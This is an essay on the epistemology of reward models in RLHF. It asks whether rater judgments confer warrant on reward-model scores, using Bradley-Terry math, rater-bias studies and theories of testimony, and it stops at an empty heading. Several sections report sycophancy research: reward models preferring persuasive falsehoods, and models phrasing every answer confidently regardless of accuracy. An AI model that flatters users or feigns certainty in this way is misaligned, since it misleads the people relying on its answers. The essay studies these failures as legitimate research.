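# Whether warrant transmits from human raters to reward models trained on their judgments

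## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for its verdict to be warranted?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers of language models train it on the choices of people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The reward model then scores new answers in those people's place, at a volume nobody could pay humans to read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have long asked whether, in arrangements like this, the good or bad standing of one judgment carries over to another that depends on it.

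Suppose a prompt asks why European summers are warmer than European winters. The explanation in answer A, written in two fluent, confident sentences, is that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. The explanation in answer B is the tilt of the Earth's axis, qualified with a "probably" and a vague recollection that the Earth may even be closest to the Sun in January. Answer B is correct on both points. A rater spends a minute comparing the two answers and picks A. If enough other raters do the same with enough similar pairs, a reward model trained on their choices will score A above B. This ranking, which is the model's verdict on the pair, is false.

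A rater's judgment can also be correct but poorly supported. Suppose another rater picks B because the hedging strikes him as modest, and a third picks B because she knows about axial tilt. Both are right, but only her judgment has warrant, which is whatever makes a judgment well supported rather than right by luck. Their picks look the same in the training data.

The first rater may have responded to polish, meaning the surface qualities of an answer, such as fluency, length, formatting and a confident tone. These qualities can vary independently of whether the answer is correct. The two answers to the summer question form a conflict pair, in which the more polished answer is the less correct one.

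### From the facts to the user

The rater draws on what she remembers or looks up about the Earth's orbit, and her recorded choice becomes a label. Raters sometimes record more than a choice. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes the eight-point scale behind Anthropic's early Claude models, on which raters marked how much better one answer was. But he reports that almost every developer reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. *Judging the Justification* (2026) observes, in a discussion of reward models that write out rationales, that a preference label identifies the preferred answer without explaining the evidence for preferring it.

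Developers then pool the labels of many raters into one dataset and leave out who chose what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced the raters' choices but does not reach the model as input. Its main examples are the rater's identity, the criterion she had in mind and her lapses of rationality. Whether she looked the answer up also fits this definition. So the dataset contains both well-grounded and groundless labels, without marking which are which.

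A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces one number at the end of an answer instead of a next word. It has trained on an enormous quantity of text before it sees any labels, and its scores may depend partly on that text as well as on the labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models by scoring every item in their vocabularies as a one-word reply to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. Two models from the same developer, built on different language models, gave their highest scores to different words, "LOVE" and "freedom". Across all ten, the choice of underlying language model accounted for some of the differences in ranking, though its effect was small compared with that of the models' standing on a common benchmark.

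After training the reward model, developers train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) laid out three steps that later work has largely kept: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimize a policy against the reward model. Finally, a user asks the policy about summer and reads something like answer A, without seeing the score or the raters.

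Reward models trained on human preferences are still standard in 2026. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists policy training, reranking, filtering and automated evaluation among their uses. It also notes a shift towards synthetic labels and language models that generate their judgments as text. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correctness directly, and Lambert describes preferences as the fallback when no right answer exists. Many prompts, like the one about summer, fall between these cases because they have a right answer but no program to check it.

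### What the score estimates

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as a function of the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the method to short clips of an agent's behaviour, compares the gap between two scores to the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings, which gives each player's chance of winning. Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. Adding five to every score changes no prediction, so a score on its own has no meaning. *Training language models to follow instructions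 with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, shifts its scores for convenience so that answers written by its labelers average zero.

Training consists in lowering a loss. For one label, the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points below. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert derives this loss from the Bradley-Terry formula and points out that it is ordinary binary classification with the rater's choice as the label.

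Now suppose that many raters compare A with B and a share p of them choose A. Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

and its slope with respect to d works out to σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is where σ(d) = p, or equivalently d = ln(p / (1 − p)). That quantity is the log-odds of choosing A. If 75% of raters choose A, the odds are three to one and the gap settles at ln 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.20. (With a unanimous vote no finite gap is best, so training needs some extra term that holds the scores down.)

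A perfectly trained reward model scores the wrong answer about summer 1.10 higher because three raters in four chose it. The Earth's orbit doesn't enter this calculation, and by the standard of its loss the model has made no mistake. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result that the loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between the raters' actual choice probabilities and the model's. A perfect fit therefore reproduces the raters' probabilities if a Bradley-Terry model can represent them, and otherwise gives the nearest probabilities that such a model can represent. The theorem holds however the raters made their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also distinguishes the human preferences that the model approximates from the true reward, which nobody observes.

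Whether the score also estimates correctness depends on how raters arrive at their choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer has a fixed true utility. Each rater perceives that utility plus a bias of her own, and picks the answer that seems higher. The difference between her biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. Under these assumptions, the gap between two answers' fitted scores equals the true gap in their utility.

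That could fail if the raters' biases don't centre on zero, as happens with shared error, a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. Suppose correctness makes B better by 0.9, but every rater adds a bonus of 2 for A's confident tone, which experiments suggest raters tend to favour. A comes out 1.1 ahead and about 75% of raters choose it, so the labels are identical to those we would get if A really were better by 1.1. Hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of the 75% but doesn't change it.

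Allowing for careless raters does not help either. The 2017 work on behaviour clips assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, the best-fitting gap for a 75% majority in the example rises from ln 3 to ln 3.5, about 1.25. The correction treats some minority votes as mistakes, so it moves the score further towards the majority's answer, which is wrong here.

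Two further complications limit how far the idealized result applies to actual reward models. First, raters seldom compare the same two answers many times. Sun and colleagues note that public leaderboards ranking language models compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times; in reward modeling, a given answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. So no one observes the 75%, and the model has to infer it from how people chose between similar answers. Second, the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues guarantees nothing about kinds of pairs that are absent from the data.

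The other complication is disagreement among raters. Their preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) counts this among the ways human choices violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, since no single set of scores can reproduce such preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters differ for hidden reasons and every pair is equally likely to be compared, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against all the alternatives. This can rank a wrong answer above the correct one that most raters preferred. If the summer example had a garbled third answer, C, 55% of raters might prefer the correct B to the fluent A, and 95% might prefer A to C, but only 60% might prefer B to C, because many of them dislike hedging more than muddle. A would then win 70% of the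 time on average and B 57.5%, so A would get the higher score even though most raters chose B over A.

A verdict in favour of A can thus mean that people tend to choose A, or that A is the better answer. A well-fitted reward model is more or less accurate by construction in the first sense. Developers need the second sense when they use scores to improve a policy, and accuracy then depends on whether people reliably choose the correct answer. The formula cannot settle that, because it is the same wherever the labels come from. Lambert notes that one can train the same Bradley-Terry model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, with correctness taking the place of preference.

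### Warrant, basis and transmission

Philosophers disagree about what warrant consists in. Evidentialists hold that a judgment has it when it fits the evidence the judge possesses. For reliabilists the judgment must come from a process that mostly delivers truths. On the proper-function account, the judge's faculties must be working as they should, in the sort of conditions that suit them, according to a design that aims at truth. (Most writers on transmission use "warrant" for some form of justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), though not all do.)

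The accounts can differ on whether the rater who picked A has warrant. If she dimly recalls a schoolteacher explaining summer by distance, an evidentialist may grant her some. A reliabilist will ask how often her method gets things right. If the method is, say, to pick the surer-sounding answer, that depends on which pairs one counts, because it does well where such answers are mostly correct and fails every time on conflict pairs. As for proper function, a habit of trusting confident speakers may serve people well among others who sound confident only when they know something, but it is far from obvious that text from a language model meets that condition.

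All three accounts have to distinguish having grounds from judging on them. A rater might have learned about axial tilt at school and be able to explain it if asked, but pick B because it is longer. She has good grounds for her choice but did not base it on them. Epistemologists would say that her choice has propositional but not doxastic justification. The literature on transmission mostly concerns propositional justification. Doxastic justification matters at least as much for a reward model, because a model trained on her choices could end up giving long answers high scores on any topic.

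A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens warrant. If the rater who picked A reads an astronomy textbook that contradicts it, she acquires a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think her judgment is false. If she learns instead that the confident tone swayed her, she acquires an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think her grounds don't support her judgment, even though it might still be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* describes a case of undercutting in which someone proves a theorem while knowing that his coffee contains a drug that causes gross errors in reasoning. Because he knows about the drug, the proof no longer fully supports his conclusion, even though his reasoning is flawless.

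By the same article's definition, one thing transmits a property to another when the second has the property in virtue of the first's having it. Causation is necessary but not sufficient for transmission, as the article shows with an example of two computers. When Alvin's computer finishes downloading some information, he dances in delight and accidentally hits the keyboard of a second computer, which then downloads the same information from the internet. The first computer's having the information caused the second to have it, but the information did not pass from one to the other.

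Something close to this could happen in a reward model. The raters' labels cause its verdicts, but the underlying language model might already have absorbed the facts about axial tilt from astronomy texts, and training on the labels might only have made the scores depend on those facts. The verdict for B and the raters' choices might then both be warranted, without the verdict's warrant coming from the raters'. Transmission requires that the verdict be warranted *because* the raters' choices were. Generation occurs when the verdict has warrant that the raters' choices lacked.

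According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inductive arguments pass on only part of the justification of their premises, and the step from labels on old answers to scores on new ones is inductive. Not every premise has to be justified, either. If 99 out of 100 observations of falling pencils are justified, the set can still justify the belief that the next pencil will fall. A dataset with a few scattered careless labels may be in a similar position, but a dataset with a shared error is not, because its bad premises all push the conclusion in the same direction. Both encyclopedia articles cover inference but not testimony, so they do not settle whether a label can pass on warrant the way one person's word does to another.

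### What could have the warrant

The term "warrant" ordinarily applies to beliefs, and it is at best controversial that reward models have any. One could hold that they have beliefs, or something close enough, because some internal state of the network represents B as the better answer. That state could then have or lack warrant in its own right, just as a rater's judgment can. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain what makes a pattern of activations a judgment.

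A more modest option is to treat a reward model's output as an instrument reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who checks the weather app on his phone and finds that it is −30°C. Nobody thinks the phone has a belief about the temperature, but its reading can still be trustworthy or not, depending on whether the sensor works and whether its range extends that low. The notion of reliability therefore applies fairly easily to reward models. The notion of evidence fits less well, because an instrument has none. The notion of basis has a counterpart, because the scores depend on some features of an answer and not on others. An experimenter can test for this by changing an answer's tone while keeping its content and checking whether the score changes.

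Proper function is hard to apply to reward models because the maker's purpose and the training objective diverge. A reward model that puts A ahead by 1.10 can work perfectly by the standard of its loss and still fail at its maker's purpose of getting good answers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer the name "reward model" because these models serve as targets for optimization and do not accurately represent human values. Asking whether a verdict is warranted would seem misplaced if the models were only targets, but developers choose the target in the hope that a policy trained towards it will give better answers, and that hope needs support.

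People who rely on a reading or a score form ordinary beliefs, which can be justified in the ordinary way. Ted does this when he infers from the reading on his phone that he has never been exposed to such cold, and a developer does it when she concludes from a score gap that A is the better answer. Her warrant may come from the raters through the model, or she may have her own grounds, such as having tested the model on questions whose answers she knew. The two can also add up. The encyclopedia's train passenger, for example, has two reasons to believe that he is not yet in Edinburgh, because he has seen the sign for Newcastle station and the ticket controller has then told him that the train is not yet in Scotland. The user of the finished policy has less evidence than the developer. She has the answer itself and perhaps a general impression of how often the system is right.

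Denying that reward models have beliefs settles only the version of the question about their internal states. A developer deciding whether to train a policy on the verdict that A beats B still needs a reason to think A is better. If her reason is that the raters judged A better, how good that reason is depends on what they based their judgment on.

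## What do raters go by, and are their judgments warranted to begin with?

If a rater's job is to pick the answer most people would like, she can do it well and still pick a wrong explanation of what causes summer. Whether her judgment is warranted therefore depends partly on what the developer wanted her to judge, and developers' instructions often don't make that clear.

### What a label is supposed to be

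Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a developer might want raters to play. Raters might extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They might provide independent evidence about some fact. Or they might have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave, which gives the designers a reason to comply even if they disagree. Each role has a different standard of success, and a reward model could inherit something different from each.

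Coyne's clearest case of extension is the InstructGPT paper. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such labels can pass on fidelity to the designers. If the designers believed that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes summer, a rater who picked answer A because she knew they believed this would have excellent grounds for her choice, but her label would be no evidence about the seasons. Coyne allows that some designers may simply want raters to track the truth, and these designers should choose raters for their ability to do so. If raters reach the truth only by imitating the designers, errors accumulate. Suppose the designers are right about 90% of pairs, and a rater agrees with them 75% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. She then picks the correct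 answer on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, of pairs.

On the evidence model, a label can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. If 75 raters in a fair sample of 100 choose answer A, that is strong evidence that people like it, but it is good evidence that A is *correct* only if the raters can tell whether it is.

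Coyne concludes from this that developers should choose raters for expertise on questions of fact and for representativeness on questions of opinion. A majority vote is usually enough for a question of fact, but on a question of opinion the developer wants to know the percentages. The Bradley-Terry loss fits percentages in both cases, so a reward model trained on labels about facts gets a target better suited to measuring opinion.

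The argument for settling facts by majority vote comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. A majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent. With five raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, as could happen on conflict pairs, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further.

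González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a more varied pool of raters would improve the labels epistemically as well as ethically, because people in different social positions have different blind spots and comparing their views exposes these. This seems right for errors that vary with background, but less obviously so for a taste for confident prose, which people of every background may share. Their argument also draws on an ideal of open discussion among members of a community, whereas raters mostly label alone and the developer pools their choices afterwards.

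Under the authority model, raters can pass on legitimacy but not warrant. A representative panel could perhaps settle whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy, but it can't settle what causes summer by voting. If the panel is unrepresentative, or the designers never agreed to be bound by it, its labels lack authority, but that doesn't make them false. Coyne thinks authority and evidence can combine, as they arguably do in a jury, whose verdict may bind people both because juries tend to get things right and because of how courts select them. For plain factual questions, though, he recommends the evidence model.

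Actual instructions tend to mix these roles. Coyne's example is again InstructGPT, whose raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this as a question about company policy, her own view or community standards, and Coyne suspects that many datasets mix answers to all three. A developer who wants to know whether A is the better explanation of summer needs evidence about a fact, and raters' choices provide it only to the extent that they track correctness.

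### What sways a rater

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of raters score 900 outputs for overall quality, from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. They used a regression to see which errors went with lower scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt's content also lowered it, but much less.

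This could mean that raters notice factual errors but don't mind them much. Another part of the experiment suggests that they have trouble judging factuality separately from other qualities. Some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so they should have marked this answer down for relevance but not for accuracy, yet they marked it down for both. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick overall impression of an answer, which then influences how they judge everything else about it.

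Their second experiment varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the language models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way, and further instructions varied how complex the language was. Raters looked for errors in the results. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves, as an estimate of the true error rates. After setting aside refusals, they got these figures for the share of outputs with a factual error:

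| Instruction to the model | Flagged by raters | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The true error rate was roughly twice as high in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, but raters flagged errors less than a third as often. In the cautious outputs, raters flagged 57% as many errors as the researchers found, and in the assertive outputs only 9% as many. The researchers knew what they were testing and admit that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, but it would take a lot of bias to produce a gap that large.

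The raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical rater can't have spent much more than two and three quarter minutes on a pair. For overall scores they earned 30 pence, which implies less than a minute and a half. A rater with so little time may have no better option than to go by how an answer sounds.

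Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, since people may perceive an answer as assertive because it is good. Raters also preferred longer outputs, up to the length at which the outputs became repetitive. More encouragingly, when raters had to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely.

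The raters in these experiments scored outputs on a scale, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied actual training labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected and published, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own beliefs. These comparisons alone predicted the raters' choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time.

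Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and in some versions of the analysis assertiveness was more predictive. Truthfulness, as GPT-4 judged it, also made an answer more likely to win. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raising an even chance to 56% corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. The bonus of 2 for a confident tone in the earlier example about summer was more than eight times as large, so that example isn't typical. These effects are averages over thousands of pairs, and they could be much larger in the few pairs where the rater cannot judge the content. GPT-4's rough comparisons will also have missed some of what raters responded to. Finally, the analysis is correlational, so it can't establish that raters chose an answer because of any of these features.

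Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One answer corrects the user and explains why, while the other argues persuasively that the user is right. To make the second answer as convincing as possible, the researchers told a language model to write subtly deceptive answers and kept the one out of 4,096 that a reward model scored highest.

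Five raters judged each pair without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so a wrong answer could win them over by being persuasive, without flattering them. The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the persuasive falsehood above the explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer was a bare denial, like "I don't think that's right", the model scored the falsehood higher 95% of the time.

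A rater who made that last choice might not be unreasonable. A bare denial gives her no reasons to believe it, and an evidentialist could say that someone who knows nothing about the subject has more evidence for the well-argued falsehood. The test was also deliberately harsh, because few wrong answers in ordinary training data are the most persuasive of four thousand attempts.

More recent work suggests that raters' pull towards agreement is weaker than expected, and often innocent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer endorsed the user's claim more strongly than its rival, and subtracted the share in which it endorsed the claim less strongly. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena,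 where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally.

They then separated valid claims from invalid ones, using a language model grader that matched human judgments about 92% of the time. When the user had made a valid factual claim, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena rightly favoured the more agreeable answer, by over 14 points. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. So the same kind of preference can look like good or bad judgment depending on whose labels one examines. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of this to the task, since a person voting for the answer she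 likes best may judge differently from someone recruited for a study of values.

### How far raters agree, with each other and with themselves

Developers often take agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Hosking and colleagues collected five sets of judgments on 200 pairs of outputs and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. They call this good agreement and attribute the difference to the effort of checking facts.

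These figures are less reassuring than they look. For a yes-or-no judgment that raters answer "yes" with probability q, Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at 2q(1 − q). Imagine raters who flag one output in twenty entirely at random. Two of them would agree on 90.5% of outputs, nearly always because neither had flagged anything, whereas the formula puts chance agreement at 9.5%. Their AC1 would be (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.90. High agreement on a rare error can therefore mean that everyone usually lets it pass, whether or not it is there. That is close to what the assertive outputs showed. (InstructGPT's 75% threshold concerned agreement with the designers, so it tells us about fidelity to them and not about how well raters agreed with one another.)

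A rater may also disagree with herself. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their earlier answers barely predicted their later ones on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to have answered anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Drawing on this finding, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that some labels are non-attitudes too.

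One study examined two datasets in which people give scores out of 100. In PRISM they score answers from language models, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. The study compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In three cases where PluriHarms had the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

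PRISM also contained 44 cases in which someone had given inconsistent scores to the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. In one, a person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them at the time. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Non-attitudes made up 57% of the 44 cases, but the sample included only inconsistent scores, so this is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which exchanges are worth having an opinion about.

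Removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority's classification of a prompt as harmful or not for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic, ideological or psychological traits that would let a developer screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

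The consistent raters were not necessarily right about those prompts. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 will be very consistent and very severe, even without paying attention to anything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also point out that consistency checks miss an important failure, which is that raters may be answering different questions. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will agree with herself perfectly, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

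This may carry over only partly to the question about summer. Choosing between two answers side by side is easier than giving a score out of 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices reflect stable preferences. The question about summer also concerns a fact that raters can know, though a rater who doesn't know it still has to choose an answer.

### When polish is good evidence

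A defender of the raters could reply that it is reasonable to go by confidence and polish. People who know a subject tend to speak about it fluently and without hedging. A carefully written answer suggests a careful writer, and a longer one may be longer because it includes more of what the reader needs. We choose doctors and plumbers partly on this sort of evidence, and would do worse if we ignored it. On this view, the rater who picks the more confident answer is using an indicator of competence that is imperfect but easy to use, as everyone does when they can't check for themselves.

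The reply is correct up to a point, but it depends on the answers being judged. Among pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, let c be the share in which the correct answer is also the more polished. A rater who always picks the more polished answer will be right with probability c. If c is 0.8, her method is decent by a reliabilist's standard, despite the conflict pairs. At 0.5 she does no better than chance, and below that she would be right more often if she picked the less polished answer.

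The error rates that Hosking and colleagues found allow a rough estimate of how well assertiveness and complexity indicated accuracy in their outputs. If a random assertive output is paired with a random cautious one, and their errors are independent, only the assertive one is accurate in 0.754 × 0.125, or 9.4%, of pairs, and only the cautious one in 0.246 × 0.875, or 21.5%. So when exactly one of the two is free of factual errors, it is the assertive one only about 30% of the time. The same calculation for complex and simple language gives 59% for the complex output. In these outputs, complexity was therefore a slightly useful cue to accuracy, while assertiveness was misleading. Yet raters flagged far fewer errors as assertiveness increased, and the errors they flagged hardly changed with complexity.

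This doesn't show that confidence is a bad cue everywhere. The cautious outputs were often shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, but an answer that avoids errors by saying little isn't necessarily good. More importantly, the language models sounded sure because they were instructed to. The experiment deliberately broke any link there might normally be between tone and knowledge.

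The connection between confidence and accuracy can also be missing when no one has tampered with it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a language model that is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. Its internal confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X". A rater can learn nothing from that tone, because expressed confidence is informative only if a speaker sounds less sure when more likely to be wrong. DeVilling also argues that raters' preferences produce such models by rewarding assertion over admissions of doubt, though he offers no data of his own for this. Whether a policy trained on such preferences goes on to mislead its raters is a separate question.

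Agreement with the user works similarly. A rater who favours it will do well on prompts where users are mostly right and badly on prompts full of misconceptions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that a dataset with many valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a broader association between agreement and reward.

A reliabilist will probably say that the cue only has to be reliable, whether or not the rater knows that it is. An evidentialist will want her to have some reason for thinking it reliable, which ordinary experience of confident people might provide. On either view, her warrant is easily defeated. If she learns that the answers came from a system told to sound authoritative, she has an undercutting defeater, because tone no longer supports her choice. If she remembers about axial tilt, she can check the content herself and should stop going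 by tone. A confident delivery was only a sign that the content might be right, and it adds little once she has checked.

Using polish as evidence creates a further problem when many raters do it. If five raters all pick answer A because it sounds sure, their five labels contain no more information about summer than A's tone did. Their errors aren't independent, so Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply. A developer who sees the unanimous vote might reasonably feel confident, even though the evidence is as weak as it would be from one rater.

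### Slips, weak cues and missing views

Calling all of this noise obscures the differences between raters who are inconsistent at random, raters who rely on a weak cue and raters who have no view. They differ in whether they had any warrant for their judgments to begin with, and in what a developer can do about the problem.

A rater who knows about axial tilt might click on A by accident, so that her label misreports a warranted judgment. Mistakes like this shrink the majority but don't reverse it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. If 80% of raters judge B better and each has a 10% chance of clicking on the wrong answer, 74% of the labels will favour B, and the best-fitting score gap will fall from 1.39 to 1.05. With enough labels, the developer can still tell which answer most raters thought was better.

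A rater who goes by tone has a basis for her judgment, but it supports the judgment poorly, or not at all on a conflict pair. Asking her again won't reveal this, because she will give the same label next week. To detect it, a developer has to change the tone while keeping the content fixed, as Hosking and colleagues tried to do with their hidden instructions. More labels from raters like her won't help, but giving raters more time and better sources might.

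A rater who has no view still produces a label, but there is no judgment behind it that could be warranted. That is a problem on all three of Coyne's models, since the rater has neither extended the designers' judgment nor given evidence, and it is hard to see what anyone could defer to. The label's effect on the data depends on how the rater picks it. Suppose 40% of raters have no view about summer, and the other 60% favour B by four to one. If the 40% choose at random, B still gets 68% of the labels. If they all pick A because it sounds surer, B gets 48% and loses.

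In the second case, removing inconsistent raters would not help, because people who always pick the surer-sounding answer are consistent. A "can't tell" button might help. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results shift dramatically when respondents can say they don't know, and a rater who could say so about summer would not have to judge by tone.

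## Can a label pass on warrant as one person's word does to another?

If someone who knows astronomy tells a friend that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes summer, the friend can come to know it too, without studying astronomy. Philosophers call this testimony, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, happens "whenever one person tells something to someone else". A rater who knows about axial tilt and picks answer B has, in a sense, told the developer that B is better. If her label works the way a person's word does, the developer could get some of her warrant from it, and so perhaps could the reward model. Whether they can depends on what warrants the friend's belief, which philosophers dispute.

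### What a speaker might hand over

On the transmission view, a speaker gives a hearer knowledge by passing on her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* separates this view into two claims. The necessity claim is that a hearer knows something through a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. The sufficiency claim is that if the speaker knows something and the hearer believes it because she said so, he comes to know it too, provided he has no undefeated defeater.

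If both claims are true, a developer can learn that B is better from the label of the rater who picked it because she knew about axial tilt, but not from the label of the rater who picked it because its hedging struck him as modest, even though the two labels look the same.

Some defenders weaken the necessity claim, requiring only that the first person in the chain of speakers knows by some means other than testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes this version to Michael Dummett, Paul Faulkner, Elizabeth Fricker and Tyler Burge. It would cover a rater who matches answers against an encyclopedia without taking in what she reads, because the astronomers behind the encyclopedia know what causes summer.

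Much of the support for the transmission view comes from an analogy with memory. A person can know something by remembering it only if he knew it before. Memory carries knowledge from one time to another, and testimony would likewise carry it from one person to another. The analogy is controversial, partly because Jennifer Lackey has argued that memory can also generate knowledge. It also fits labels poorly. Someone who remembers that axial tilt causes summer still has that thought, even if she has forgotten where she learned it. A label records only that B beat A, so nobody could work out from it what causes summer.

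The inheritance view concerns evidence rather than knowledge. Burge, Faulkner, David Owens and Frederick Schmitt, among others, hold that a hearer's belief is justified by whatever evidence justifies the speaker's. In Owens's example, someone proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true. On this view, the friend's belief rests on the proof even though he hasn't seen it. Likewise, a developer who accepts the label of the rater who knows about axial tilt would have the astronomical evidence for B without having seen it. If she accepts the label of the rater who liked the hedging, her only evidence would be that B sounds modest.

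The two views can have different implications when a speaker has good evidence for something false. A rater might pick A because of a misprint in a normally reliable textbook. A isn't better, so she doesn't know that it is and has no knowledge to transmit. But she may well be justified in believing it, and on the inheritance view a developer could be justified too.

### Raters who don't believe their own labels

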